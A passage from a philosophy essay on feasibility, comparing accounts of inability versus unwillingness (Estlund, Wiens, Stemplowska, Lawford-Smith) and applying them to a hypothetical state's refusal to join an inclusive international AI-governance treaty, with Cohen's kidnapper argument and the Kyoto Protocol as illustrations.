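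Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, suggest looking at why an action is improbable. They describe a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed instead of watching his daughter play hockey. The only reason he is unlikely to be at the game is that he is unlikely to try to get there. But someone with no medical training would probably fail at brain surgery however hard he tried. Brennan and Southwood therefore count an action as feasible only if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed if he tried, a view philosophers call the conditional account.

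They mean it to cover collective agents too, such as the Australian government and Wal-Mart. Southwood later used the Australian government to illustrate both possible verdicts. It is strongly disposed not to process and resettle refugees on its own soil, but it could do so, because it would succeed if it tried. It could not eradicate recreational drug use, because no attempt has a reasonable prospect of working.

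North's joining the inclusive regime resembles the resettlement of refugees, in that North has the means to join and only needs to try. Joining here means only that North signs the treaty, admits inspectors and keeps the rules. Whether three states could make the regime work together is a separate question.

A defender of the exclusive regime might reply that North's refusal was inevitable, given its history, its interests and the people who run it. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) answers a similar argument with the example of Joe, who is so uncaring that prior causes guarantee he will never try to help his neighbour. Joe would still tend to succeed if he tried, so he can help her. If an action were infeasible whenever prior causes guaranteed that it wouldn't happen, and everything that happens is guaranteed by prior causes, then only what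 actually happens would be feasible. No institution could fail the comparative benefit clause, because it would never have any alternatives.

### When the agent cannot try

The conditional account judges feasibility by what would happen if an agent tried, but for some agents the only difficulty is trying. Southwood supposes that the champion swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and that someone is drowning off a beach where there are harmless jellyfish in the water. Phelps would easily manage the rescue if he somehow overcame the phobia and tried, but there is no prospect of his doing so. The conditional account implies that the rescue is feasible for him, and therefore that we can't rebut the claim that he ought to save the drowning person by saying that he is unable to. Many people find this hard to believe, though some, including Estlund and Lawford-Smith, accept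 it.

Philosophers have discussed such cases for decades. Keith Lehrer described a man who can't touch red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Susan Wolf described a woman attacked on a dark street who is so paralysed by fear that she can't even consider screaming. Kadri Vihvelin replied that the woman can scream, since she knows how to and doesn't have laryngitis, but she can't bring herself to. In Vihvelin's view, we confuse this with being unable to scream.

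Southwood and Gilabert (2016), in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity*, argue that this response fails whichever way we understand "bring herself to". It might mean acting on a choice reached by deliberating. Terror could then stop the woman from bringing herself to scream but leave her able to scream spontaneously, as Vihvelin needs. But a conditional account based on deliberate choice gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. If a friend throws a cricket ball at you as you walk through her door, you may be able to catch it, even though you would miss it if you stopped to deliberate.

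Alternatively, "bring herself to" might mean acting on any choice at all, however quick. Nobody acts intentionally without a choice in this wider sense. If the woman can't choose to scream, she can't scream intentionally, and it is hard to see in what sense she is still able to scream.

The conditional account does seem to have a gap here, but it concerns only agents who can't choose. North's government understands the proposal and has chosen to keep its lead. To defend North with the swimmer's case, someone would have to show that wanting something very much can make an agent unable to choose to give it up.

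### Bill and the line behind him

Estlund's 2011 paper is about the more ordinary motives of selfishness and partiality, because critics often object to egalitarian and socialist theories of justice by saying that people are, and always will be, too selfish and partial to live up to them. He leaves aside phobias, addictions and compulsions, and allows that some of them may cancel a duty.

Estlund grants for the sake of argument that "ought" implies "can". He then describes Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road because wrapping it and putting it out for collection is more trouble. Bill has no phobia or illness. He is deeply selfish, and although he wishes he had more willpower, he can't bring himself to stop. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that his selfishness frees him from the duty not to dump rubbish. If Bill still has that duty, and people have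 duties only to do what they can, then Bill can stop dumping. So being unable to bring oneself to do something is not the same as being unable to do it.

Estlund explains the difference with his own version of the conditional account. A person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. Bill may never try, or may give up halfway to the kerb, but he would get there if he kept going.

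Estlund then imagines people lining up for a moral opinion on their behaviour. Behind Bill stand Nina and Kim, who are selfish in exactly the same way, and each gets the answer Bill got. The answer would be the same even if the line contained every human being. Estlund concludes that "ought" does not imply "can will", even if the motive is part of human nature. He adds that the opposite view would have an absurd result, because a theory of justice could not forbid cruelty if people were cruel by nature.

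He does not think we can ignore such motives when making plans. Some men can't stand to be in a business meeting with a woman, and in some practical contexts we have to take that as given. But they still ought to attend meetings without discriminating.

The same reasoning applies to governments. If North's attachment to its lead doesn't make joining infeasible for North, that doesn't change even if a diplomat is right that every great power in North's position would be just as attached.

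In *The Relevance of Human Nature*, Southwood (2015) accepts the verdict on Bill but rejects the step from Bill to the whole line. A trait can be typical of people without being part of their nature. Hardly anyone could bring themselves to turn up naked at the office, but this is largely because of social norms, and a person could weaken the hold of those norms by spending time with naturists, for example. Southwood holds that a trait is part of human nature only if there is little or nothing the person could have done to change it.

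Suppose that Bill's dumping met this condition. Even if he had taken anti-dumping classes and read about the environmental damage, he would still be just as unable to bring himself to stop. It is then no longer obvious that Bill acts wrongly. This looks like a sound correction, but Southwood thinks that very few politically important traits are so hard to change. Selfish people rarely reform, but Dickens's Scrooge was able to. When someone objects that a theory is contrary to human nature, Southwood would first doubt whether it is.

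His condition also sets a demanding standard for claims about how great powers behave. To show that North is unable to join, one would have to show that it could have done little or nothing in the past to make itself willing. Counting how often leading states have given up an advantage would not be enough. It is hard to believe that North could have done so little, since it replaces its ministers and rewrites its strategy from time to time.

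### Failing after an honest effort

Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, thinks Estlund's argument is too quick. He first challenges Lawford-Smith's reason for assuming that the agent tries, which was that we don't want to excuse people merely for being unwilling. Wiens objects that this assumes what she needs to prove, that a lack of motivation never makes a person unable. Estlund's argument avoids this objection because it rests on our judgement about Bill. Wiens therefore accepts Estlund's formula for the sake of argument and asks what "try and not give up" could mean.

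Wiens holds that a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she made repeated attempts in good faith. Trying, in this sense, takes more than making a start but less than completing every step that leads to the result. If it meant completing every step, someone who can't do a backflip would count as able to perform a reverse two-and-a-half somersault from a 10-metre platform, provided that she would manage it if she completed all the parts, backflip included. If trying meant only making a start, a Bill who set off for the community bin every week, lost interest halfway and dropped his bag by the road would count as unable to reach the bin.

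Wiens illustrates this with two would-be authors. Danny writes a few pages, finds after a week that it is hard work, and never thinks about the book again. Claudia writes excellent prose and keeps going for a year, through serious setbacks, until despair and lack of confidence defeat her. She tries again two years later with a new idea, and several more times after that, and each attempt ends the same way. Danny may well be able to write a book. Wiens says that Claudia can't, because she lacks the resilience to finish one.

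Wiens's political example is a country under a paranoid dictator who attacks dissidents and their families. The dictator is weaker than he looks and would give way if 2 per cent of the population joined a sustained protest, but nobody knows this. Maggie is typical of the 2 per cent most committed to removing him. Over several years, she repeatedly resolves to tell her husband or her closest friend that she wants to organise a protest, but each time she is too afraid to speak. Wiens concludes that Maggie is unable to organise a protest. Since the most committed people are like her, the society is unable to build a democracy, and justice does not require it to.

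Wiens then draws the stronger conclusion that what justice demands would depend partly on how likely people are to find the motivation. The argument is that a person who "tends to succeed" must succeed in a high enough proportion of the possible situations in which she makes honest attempts. If Claudia finished a book in 75 per cent of them, we might call her able to write one, but not if she finished in only 5 per cent.

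In *Reply to Wiens*, Estlund (2015) answers with two further characters. One, Tal, is a lawyer who gives up his practice to write a book. He works hard for months but eventually, very reluctantly, stops writing because he wants to be a lawyer. If this happens several times, Tal is unable to write a book under Wiens's definition, though he seems simply to have made a difficult decision.

Janna rightly believes she ought to keep her money out of companies in apartheid South Africa. She can afford to, and for a long time she does, forgoing tens of thousands of dollars. Eventually she gives in and invests. Because she made an honest effort, she counts as unable to keep her money out under Wiens's definition, and so is freed from the duty to do it.

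Wiens might reply that Tal changed his mind and no longer lacked any motivation he wanted to have. Janna's case is harder to explain away, because she still believes she ought to stay out but invests for the money. Her years of restraint are to her credit, but they don't seem to have taken away her ability to refuse a profitable investment.

Estlund can also accept part of what Wiens says about Maggie. If fear seizes her muscles or stops her thinking straight, further effort would not help, so she is unable to speak by Estlund's definition too. He compares her situation to climbing a tall ladder. Most people come to rungs that they very much don't want to climb, and stop there, though they could go on. If they went higher, they might become too frightened to function as agents. Wiens's description leaves unclear whether Maggie is very reluctant to speak or too frightened to function, and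 much depends on which it is.

Wiens and Estlund also disagree about cruelty. Suppose that people gave in to cruel impulses only after an honest struggle. On Wiens's definition, they would be unable to refrain, so justice could not forbid cruelty. Wiens suggests a reply, borrowed from Peter Graham, that duties to act depend on what a person can do but duties to refrain do not. Estlund answers that a person can be cruel by watching someone suffer vicious ridicule that would be easy to stop, so the duty not to be cruel is partly a duty to act. Wiens offers no other reply, and the problem of cruelty seems to me the most serious difficulty for his definition.

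### What an incentive would change

Stemplowska (2020), in *The incentives account of feasibility*, focuses on the agent's motive instead of its effort. In a simplified version of her definition, an action is feasible if some incentive would make the agent likely to perform it successfully. In her view, an agent is merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would move it to act.

Bill would probably find the willpower to deal with his rubbish if he got $500 a bag for it, so he can do it now. Estlund himself mentions a doctor who can't bring himself to work four more hours a week to help a dozen extra patients but would do it for slightly more pay, and it would be strange to call that doctor unable. If no reward or threat would get Phelps into the water, however, the rescue is infeasible for him under Stemplowska's definition. She thinks Estlund's account is too permissive, and she would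 reject some of the duties he accepts.

The definition needs an exception for conscience. A woman whom no reward or threat could induce to torture a child would count as unable, like Phelps, even though she refuses because she thinks torture is wrong. Stemplowska therefore also treats an agent as unwilling if only its belief that the act is wrong stops an incentive from moving it.

Her view that feasibility depends on difficulty and not on costliness fits how incentives work. A payment can compensate an agent for a cost, but it can't immediately give them a skill they lack. So if an incentive alone gets an agent to do something, the obstacle was probably its cost to that agent.

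This also gives her a reason to reject tests based on good faith. Claudia's honest efforts show only how far she got with the motives she had. If a publisher's offer of a million dollars for the finished manuscript would have kept her writing through the bad weeks, then Wiens's test treats a lack of motivation as a lack of ability. His test may also give different results for the same person, depending on what was at stake when she tried.

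Stemplowska's test uses a hypothetical incentive only to find out what an agent can do, and nobody has to offer it. So the test works even if the incentive would be monstrous to offer. Estlund's example is amputating the hands of thieves, which might end theft but which nobody should do.

Another problem troubles me more. Wolfgang Schwarz considers a person so afraid of spiders that he would not try to pick one up even to save his family. Schwarz is unsure whether this person lacks an ability or has an aversion so strong that no incentive could outweigh it, and testing with incentives can't tell us which. Under such a test, an agent who wanted something absolutely, and not for moral reasons, would count as unable to give it up, while an agent who wanted it a little less would count as unwilling, so a more extreme preference would make a better excuse. For North the problem is mostly theoretical,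 since every threat and reward would fail only if a government valued its lead in AI above its own survival.

### North's refusal under each test

The accounts differ on several of these people but agree on North. The table assumes that Danny has the talent to write a book. It applies each definition literally to Phelps, though Estlund and Wiens both set phobias aside.

| Agent | Would succeed if it tried | Would succeed if it tried and did not give up | Would succeed after repeated good-faith attempts | Would act given some incentive |
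|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danny, who stops after a week | Unable | Able | Able | Able |
| Claudia, who despairs after long effort | Unable | Able | Unable | Able if a reward would keep her writing |
| Janna, who gives in to profit | Unable | Able | Unable | Able |
| Phelps, who cannot enter the water | Able | Able | Able | Unable |
| North, which prefers to keep its lead | Able | Able | Able | Able |

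Janna counts as able in the last column because money drew her back into South African companies, and an equal sum would presumably have kept her out. North counts as able in every column because its refusal is simply a policy preference. It has not tried to join and failed, and nothing in the example suggests that every offer would fail to persuade it. On all of these accounts, North's preference not to take part is no reason to remove the inclusive regime from the comparison.

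Different facts about North could change the answers. Suppose its government had entered talks in earnest three times, drafting the necessary laws and setting aside money for inspectors, but had walked out each time because a new system had widened its lead. On Wiens's definition, this record would be evidence that North is unable to join. On Estlund's, North would be like Janna, repeatedly giving in to the same temptation, and I think most observers would see it that way.

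Applying Stemplowska's test would require evidence about offers. A government that turns down a share of chip revenue has not shown that it would turn down a security guarantee, or that it would hold out against an embargo. Its own statements aren't much help, because a government hoping for a better offer has reason to seem immovable. Its past bargains may be more informative. If North once gave up a lead in another military technology in return for something it wanted, some offer would probably persuade it to give up this one.

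Selective reluctance is also evidence against a claim of general inability. Estlund imagines a high glass bridge that someone would have to cross to save lives. A general fear of heights might excuse a person for not crossing. It would not excuse someone who could cross to save a cat but not a human being, or who could cross only for people of their own race. If North admits inspectors from East but says it can't bring itself to admit any from South, a general inability to tolerate inspection does not explain its refusal.

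An alternative still counts even if someone has a good excuse for refusing it. On Estlund's view, an excuse reduces blame without cancelling the duty, so the frightened person at the bridge may escape blame but still ought to cross. If North's government dreaded foreign inspectors after a terrible invasion, we might sympathise and judge its refusal less harshly, but our sympathy would not affect whether North could end that refusal.

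North might instead argue that the inclusive regime is too demanding. Estlund has an example that separates this defence from a claim of inability. In Plato's ideal city, parents would hand over their babies for the community to raise, and many parents could not bring themselves to do it. Estlund argues that if they may keep their children, the reason can't be that refusing is natural or common, but it could be that special concern for one's own child is reasonable. North could argue that special concern for its own security is reasonable too, but it would then be defending a choice, and other states could examine its reasons.

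### Whether governments can have phobias

For a government, trying means things like appointing negotiators, introducing a bill and finding the money, and outsiders can often see whether it has done these things. It is less clear what a government's equivalent of a phobia would be.

Suppose that North's president panics at the thought of foreign inspectors and could not sign the treaty even to save her own life. She may be as incapable as Phelps, but North can still sign. Phelps has no part of himself unaffected by jellyfish that could decide for him, whereas a state can replace its president or let its foreign minister sign. One official's motivational inability makes the state unable to sign only if its rules let no one else sign and provide no way to replace her.

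According to what Estlund calls the ability bridge principle, a society can meet a standard only if its members are able to do what that requires. If North's engineers did not know how to open their data centres to inspection without shutting them down, North could not promise inspections for next week. If the engineers merely hated the idea, the principle would give us no reason to call North unable. The principle states only a necessary condition. Southwood adds that even if every member of a group could do their part, whether they could do it together is a separate question, and the answer may depend on divisions inside the state.

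Fear like Maggie's could spread through a whole government. Suppose an armed faction in North threatened to kill any legislator who voted for the treaty, along with the legislator's family, and members who meant to vote for it kept falling silent in the chamber. Wiens would say that the legislators, and therefore North, were unable to approve the treaty. Estlund would say this only of legislators too terrified to function. Neither would say it of a legislator who only feared losing the next election, since she faces an ordinary risk and can decide to accept it.

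Limits on understanding make the boundary harder to draw. Berg (2022), in *Which Limitations Block Requirements?*, objects that Estlund lets theories of justice bend to people's cognitive limits but not to their motivational ones, and argues that he has no principled way to separate the two. Because a cognitive limit can defeat people however long they persevere, Berg thinks some ordinary motivational limits can be real inabilities too. If the members of a cabinet in the middle of a banking collapse can't concentrate on verification methods for more than a few minutes, it may be impossible to say whether they can't follow the proposal or can't make themselves care about it. Berg's objection has some force in that case, but it doesn't help a government that has read the proposal, understood it and turned it down.

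The closest match for the swimmer is probably a government that can't reach decisions. Suppose every coalition in North fell apart as soon as the treaty came up, leaving nobody with the authority to sign or refuse. North then could not choose to join, whatever East or South offered. Joining would be infeasible until North had a government able to decide.

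## Agreements that need several states

North can sign a treaty whatever the other states do, but an inclusive regime also requires East to sign, South to accept the terms, and all three governments to keep the rules for years. The conditional account judges what one agent can do by supposing that the agent tries. We could extend it to treaties by supposing that every state tries, but that sometimes gives a strange answer.

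### Everyone touching their nose

Stemplowska gives the example of everyone on Earth who can touch their nose doing so at the same moment next Tuesday. Each person could do it in a second, and success would be practically certain if they all tried. Under the conditional account, the outcome is therefore feasible, yet it seems plainly infeasible.

To address this, she adds the condition that each party must be able to know what its part is. Nobody could tell several billion people by Tuesday, so most of them would never learn that they had a part.

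In *Replies to critics*, Estlund (2020) discusses another of her examples. Two strangers sit in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons. They cannot communicate, and a third person will live only if both press the same number. Each stranger can press any button, but if they pick at random their chance of matching is 1 in 1,000, however hard they try. Estlund agrees that they are unable to save the person, but he also remarks that both might well press button 1 because it stands out. So the condition requires people to know their parts, but they can sometimes work these out without communicating.

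Collins disagrees about the noses in *Abilities and Obligations*. She thinks humanity is able to touch its noses, and that this sounds ludicrous only because so few people would bother. If aliens told everyone to touch their noses or the planet would be destroyed, nobody would doubt that humanity could do it. She warns against calling people unable when they are only unwilling. But the aliens' message would give people information as well as a reason. Someone who has never heard of the plan can't carry it out by wanting to, so the example doesn't refute Stemplowska's condition. Collins's warning is stronger when everyone already knows what to do.

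A few governments negotiating a treaty are usually in that position. North, East and South have embassies in one another's capitals, and they can write each state's part into a draft, down to the sites that inspectors may visit. A vague treaty could still fail the condition. If it required members to prevent "dangerous" training runs without defining which runs were dangerous, three sincere governments might enforce three different rules. Unlike the strangers, they could keep negotiating until the text was clear.

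A group can fail even when every member knows their part. Collins holds that a group is able to produce an outcome only if its members can act in a pattern that would robustly secure it. If fifty philosophers each throw a dart at a bull's eye, at least one will nearly always miss, so the group is not able to hit fifty out of fifty.

A treaty that needs every member to comply is less likely to hold the more members it has. Suppose each member has a 0.95 chance of keeping the rules for a decade, independently of the others. With three members, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95³, or about 0.86. With fifty, it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. If the fifty-member treaty works as long as at least 45 members comply, the chance that it works is about 0.96. A large agreement that can survive a few defaulters may therefore be much more feasible than one that needs everybody, even if the members are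 equally reliable in both.

### Whether feasibility needs an agent

Asking what the three states can do together treats them as one agent, and without a common government they may not be one. Lawford-Smith's requirement of an agent excludes groups that have no way of deciding together. A council with a voting rule meets the requirement, but three delegations that each take instructions from their own capital probably don't.

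The states could become an agent by setting up such a council, but no state can do that alone. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, finds that this difficulty recurs. Suppose four strangers could lift a piano off a trapped child if they organised. Whether one of them ought to start organising depends on whether he reasonably believes that the others will join in. If he doesn't, he might first have to get them to join, and that may depend on other people in turn. The series stops only when he reasonably believes that the others will do their share.

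Lawford-Smith (2015) argues in *What 'We'?* that it is a mistake to attribute obligations to uncoordinated groups. She thinks this is particularly unhelpful to people who want to know what morality requires of them when they can bring about some good only with others. A minister who hears that "humanity" must agree on rules for AI does not learn what her own ministry should do.

Southwood objects that this restriction leaves out too much of politics. We sensibly ask whether democracy is feasible in Equatorial Guinea, and we don't seem to be asking whether some person or organisation could install it. Perhaps democracy could realistically arise there only if its institutions evolved gradually and social norms then kept them going. If every claim about feasibility presupposed an agent, many ordinary political claims would rest on a false presupposition. Rewriting them as claims about individuals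 would leave out obstacles in the relations between people, such as distrust.

An inclusive AI regime could conceivably grow in this way. National regulators might copy one another's rules on frontier training for twenty years, until the same rules applied everywhere and governments came to expect compliance. Nobody would have founded it, yet it would be odd to say afterwards that it had never been feasible. But a treaty exists only if particular governments adopt it, so Lawford-Smith's demand for an agent seems reasonable in that case.

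Collins takes a position between them, on which an unorganised group can have abilities but not obligations. Over the years, thousands of walkers can wear a path through a forest without any one of them making it and without ever deciding anything together. We explain the path better by crediting the group with the ability to make it. But obligations are supposed to guide action, and Collins argues that only something that can make decisions can have them. She concludes that humanity can probably alleviate global warming but has no obligation to.

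This division suits the comparative benefit clause. The inclusive regime has to be feasible to count as an alternative, but nobody has to show that "the three states" form a single agent with a duty to create it. Deciding what each government owes is a separate task, and Lawford-Smith is right to want the governments named for it.

### Two surgeons on a golf course

Assigning responsibility to each party separately can also go wrong. In an example from Estlund, a patient will die, though not painfully, unless he has an operation. Slice and Patch could save him if Slice made the incision and Patch stitched it up, but an incision left unstitched would make his death agonising. Both go golfing, and each would have gone even if the other had stayed to operate.

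Slice, the first surgeon, seems right not to cut, since nobody will stitch, and Patch, the second, has no wound to stitch. Yet it seems wrong that the patient is left to die. Estlund points out that three claims cannot all be true here: leaving the patient to die is morally wrong, nothing is morally wrong unless some agent had an obligation to act differently, and neither surgeon had such an obligation.

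He responds by allowing a kind of moral requirement that applies to a combination of acts and not to any agent. He calls it a plural requirement. It is a plural requirement that S does x and T does y if:

- S's doing x would oblige T to do y;
- T's doing y would oblige S to do x; and
- it ought to be the case that S does x and T does y.

Without the last condition, the surgeons could satisfy the definition's demands by both playing golf.

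Opening data centres to inspection might have the same structure. If North opened its sites while East kept its own closed, East might learn North's secrets and race ahead, which could be worse than having no inspections. Perhaps neither state ought to open its sites alone, even though the two ought to open them together.

Stemplowska would deny that the surgeons can save the patient. She compares them to the strangers with the buttons, who can't do their parts. Estlund replies that Slice knows exactly where to cut and Patch knows how to stitch. A musician whose partner won't turn up can still know how to play her half of a duet. His reply seems right for governments that have a detailed draft agreement, because each can read what it would have to do and would still know this if the others didn't take part.

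Fault is harder to assign when nobody acts. Lawford-Smith imagines a removal company whose four members drop a piano on a child, and it takes all four to lift it. Each ought to lift his share unless he reasonably believes that another will not. If each has good evidence that the others are about to run away, the company can be to blame for leaving the child under the piano even though no member is to blame for failing to lift.

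Doubting that the others will help lift a piano doesn't always excuse a man from lifting. If three of the four men are already bending down with their hands on the piano, the fourth can't use that excuse. Each man's share also includes trying to persuade the others. And if all four agree in advance not to lift, each may be right that lifting alone is futile, but they are to blame for the agreement.

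A state that cites another's refusal should therefore be able to show that it asked, and that it would have joined if the other had said yes. Neither surgeon could show this, since each would have played golf anyway. A government can show that it is willing to join by making a conditional offer. In an example Collins quotes from the philosopher David Velleman, one person offers to go for a walk if the other will, and the walk is settled when the other accepts. Treaties often work like this. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, did not bind any country until at least 55 had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

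A clause of this kind would help if North and East were each holding back only because they feared acting alone. It wouldn't help in the example, because North prefers to keep its lead even if East joins. East would probably join if North did, so East's inaction doesn't excuse North's.

### Feasible for whom

Lawford-Smith distinguishes between whether an outcome is feasible and whether it is feasible for a particular agent. It is feasible *that* Jonathan run ten kilometres if anyone could act to bring this about. Stephanie might be able to, by threatening to put dairy products in all his vegan meals. Whether the run is feasible *for* Jonathan depends on what he can do himself. Similarly, South might be able to press North into an inclusive regime if it controlled a mineral that chip-makers needed, but in the example it has no such leverage.

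Some invented probabilities show how much the choice of agent matters. Suppose that the chance of each state being willing to join, if the others make a serious effort, is 0.05 for North, 0.8 for East and 0.9 for South, and that these chances are independent. As before, the inclusive regime has a 0.7 chance of success if all three states try. As in Lawford-Smith's scalar test, we assume only that the agent in question tries. The table extends this test to pairs of states.

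| Whose effort we assume | Whose willingness is uncertain | Chance of the inclusive regime |
|---|---|---|
| South | North and East | 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.028 |
| East and South | North | 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 |
| North | East and South | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504 |
| North and East | South | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| All three | None | 0.7 |

The inclusive regime is infeasible for South alone by any ordinary standard, though it passes the binary test, as almost everything does. It is feasible for North and East together, and even for North alone if we use Stemplowska's threshold of 50 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on treating North and East as a single agent.

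East's help hardly improves South's chance of getting the full inclusive regime, but it makes part of that regime available. East and South could adopt the same rules for each other and leave a place open for North. The benefit would be less than 85 because North's chips would remain outside the rules. If it were 50, East and South would get 30 of the 65 that the full regime adds over having no agreement. This partial agreement would provide 10 less than the exclusive regime, but North could not prevent it by staying out.

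The Kyoto Protocol entered into force in 2005 without the United States, which had produced more than a third of the industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States never ratified it, but enough other countries did for it to take effect.

South's obstacle is other people's unwillingness, which *Making sense of feasibility constraints* calls a "Rubber Wall" to distinguish it from natural laws, shortages of resources and limits on the agent's own abilities. North does not face a Rubber Wall when it is the only one unwilling.

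Southwood's *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* gives another reason to name the agent. He argues that the function of feasibility claims is to determine which actions are worth deliberating about. If we can't eliminate poverty, it is out of place for us to decide either to eliminate it or not to. South's cabinet is in much the same position with the full inclusive regime, which it can neither adopt nor turn down on everyone's behalf. North's cabinet has considered joining and decided against it, which makes sense only if joining was an option for North.

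Anyone who says that an AI regime is or isn't feasible should therefore say for whom. When North's negotiator tells South that the inclusive regime isn't feasible, the claim may be true of South's options but false of North's. Buchanan and Keohane's clause doesn't specify whose options count. But North and East would run the exclusive regime and ask South to accept it, and the inclusive regime is feasible for those two.

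### Whose refusal is it?

"North" may be too coarse an answer. Lawford-Smith notes that we need to know who a group's members are before we can work out what its obligation means for them. For Australia they might be the citizens, the members of parliament or only the prime minister. Silva (2023), in *The Philosophy of Feasibility*, argues that feasibility consists only in which agents exist and what abilities they have, and he rejects one important argument for counting states and other organisations as agents. If states are not agents, "North refuses" has to be shorthand for a claim about people in North. Even if states are agents, we need to know which people can commit them.

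Under the US Constitution, the president can make a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must agree, so 34 can block a treaty that the president and the other 66 want.

In July 1997, while governments were still negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. The Byrd-Hagel resolution opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the US economy, or that set new emissions limits for developed countries without also setting them for developing countries in the same period. The final protocol set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

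Clinton, the Senate and each individual senator were in different positions, though people often describe this simply as the United States refusing to join. For Clinton, the senators' attitudes were a soft but severe constraint. The Senate could not consent to a treaty that no president had submitted. A single senator could say that changing one vote would have made no difference, since 67 were needed. But this excuse is weaker than the surgeons', because a lone vote for a treaty does the treaty no harm, whereas an incision without stitches makes the patient's death worse.

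The president and the senators together had all the authority they needed, so ratification was feasible for them as a group. A group can lack an ability because conditions prevent its members from organising. Lawford-Smith thinks the German army was probably unable to overthrow Hitler, because any soldier who began to plan a coup would soon have confided in an informer, and the penalty was death. US senators, by contrast, could discuss a treaty openly and count the likely votes.

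The 95–0 vote also did not show that the Senate would reject every climate treaty. The resolution wasn't binding, and the Senate passed it more than four months before the protocol existed. The senators objected to particular terms, including one that other governments also wanted. In Berlin in 1995, the parties to the UN climate convention had agreed that the negotiations would not introduce new commitments for developing countries. The vote did show that an agreement on the Berlin terms was in serious trouble.

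The United States can also join some international agreements without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement on his own authority in 2016. His successor later withdrew on the same basis, which suggests that this route is easier but less durable. A willing president might still be able to join an AI agreement that could never win 67 votes, if existing law already allowed the president to carry out its terms.

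Suppose North's president favours the inclusive regime but her legislature does not. When she says "we can't join", she may be accurately describing her own options this year. But she would be wrong about North as a whole, because she and the legislators could agree to join. South's negotiators should ask her which legislators object, and to which terms.

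## Whether a state may cite its own refusal

Suppose now that North's president and legislature agree not to join the inclusive regime, although they could. North's negotiator then tells South that the inclusive regime will not happen, so South should accept the exclusive one. The forecast is accurate, and South may have to plan around it. But the negotiator speaks for the government whose decision makes it accurate. The philosopher G. A. Cohen analysed arguments of this kind in his Tanner Lectures at Stanford, *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), although his subject was income tax.

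### The tax cut and the kidnapper

In March 1988 Nigel Lawson, Margaret Thatcher's chancellor of the exchequer, cut Britain's top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. Defenders of the cut said that it helped the poor, because talented people would work harder if they kept more of their earnings, and their extra output would bring in more tax or create more jobs. Cohen sets out the defence as an argument against restoring the old rate:

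1. Inequalities are justified when they make the worst-off people better off.
2. The talented rich produce more at 40 per cent than at 60 per cent, and the worst off gain as a result.
3. So the top rate should stay at 40 per cent.

Cohen accepts a version of the first step, which he takes from Rawls, whose difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, or at least do them no harm. Cohen doesn't dispute the second step either, but he argues that it is true because the rich would choose to work less at the higher rate. The inequality is necessary for helping the poor only because of a choice that the rich could make differently.

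He compares this with an argument about a kidnapping:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. This kidnapper will not return this child unless its parents pay.
3. So the parents should pay.

If we set aside worries such as encouraging more kidnappings, a friend of the family could offer this argument as good advice. If the kidnapper offers it to the parents himself, the principle and the facts are the same, and the conclusion still follows. But the parents can ask him why he won't return the child, which would be pointless to ask the friend. The kidnapper makes the second premise true, and he has no acceptable reason for doing so.

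Cohen generalises this into his interpersonal test. We imagine any member of a society putting an argument for a policy to any other member. If some speaker would face a demand for justification that he couldn't meet, the argument does not provide a "comprehensive" justification of the policy. A comprehensive justification requires that the behaviour the argument predicts is justified. So an argument can fail the test even if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them.

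To apply the test to the tax cut, Cohen imagines highly paid managers explaining to people who can't afford to heat their homes that a higher top rate would make them even poorer. A poor listener asks why the managers would work less, when they would still be much better off than she is if they worked just as hard. The managers can't answer that the inequality is necessary to help her, because she is asking why they make it necessary. If they say that everyone has to accept the reality of the situation, they are presenting their own intention as a fact beyond their control.

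A single manager might add that one person's choice makes no difference to the economy. Cohen replies that a member of a large gang of kidnappers could say the same, but that wouldn't justify his part in holding the child.

### North's argument in the same form

North's case for the exclusive regime looks like this:

1. States should adopt whichever feasible arrangement brings the most benefit.
2. The inclusive regime is infeasible, because North refuses to join it.
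3. Of the feasible arrangements, the exclusive regime brings the most benefit.
4. So states should adopt the exclusive regime.

The second step fails no matter who makes the argument. A government that understands a proposal but prefers to keep its lead is unwilling rather than unable to join. The kidnapper's argument avoids this error because he says only that he won't return the child.

North could copy him and say only that it will not join the inclusive regime. That is true, but the conclusion no longer follows, because the inclusive regime is still feasible and brings more benefit. It follows only that accepting the exclusive regime is better than having no agreement, given that North won't join the inclusive one and South can't make it join. South's own advisers could make this narrower argument to their government.

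North can't use this argument to justify the regime, however. If North's minister presents it, South can ask why North won't join the inclusive regime. The minister can't reply that the inclusive regime is unavailable, because South is asking why North keeps it unavailable. And if she sincerely believes that states should adopt the most beneficial arrangement, she has a reason to change North's policy.

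Holbo (2009), in *Justice For We But Not For Me!*, compares Cohen's point to Moore's paradox. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" may be true of someone, but that person can't sincerely say it. Similarly, the exclusive regime may be the best arrangement that will actually come about, but North can't sincerely cite the common benefit as its reason for blocking a better one. Cohen notes that this sort of incoherence depends on the wording of the first premise. North could avoid it by saying that restricted states should accept whatever leaves them better off, but South could still ask North to justify its refusal.

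Another difficulty with letting a refusal remove an option is that both sides can do it. When Cohen gave his lectures, Lithuania was trying to leave the Soviet Union. He imagines Moscow's generals arguing that bloodshed should be avoided and that, since they will intervene if the Lithuanians persist, the Lithuanians should give up. The Lithuanians can reply that they will persist even if the generals intervene, so the generals should not intervene.

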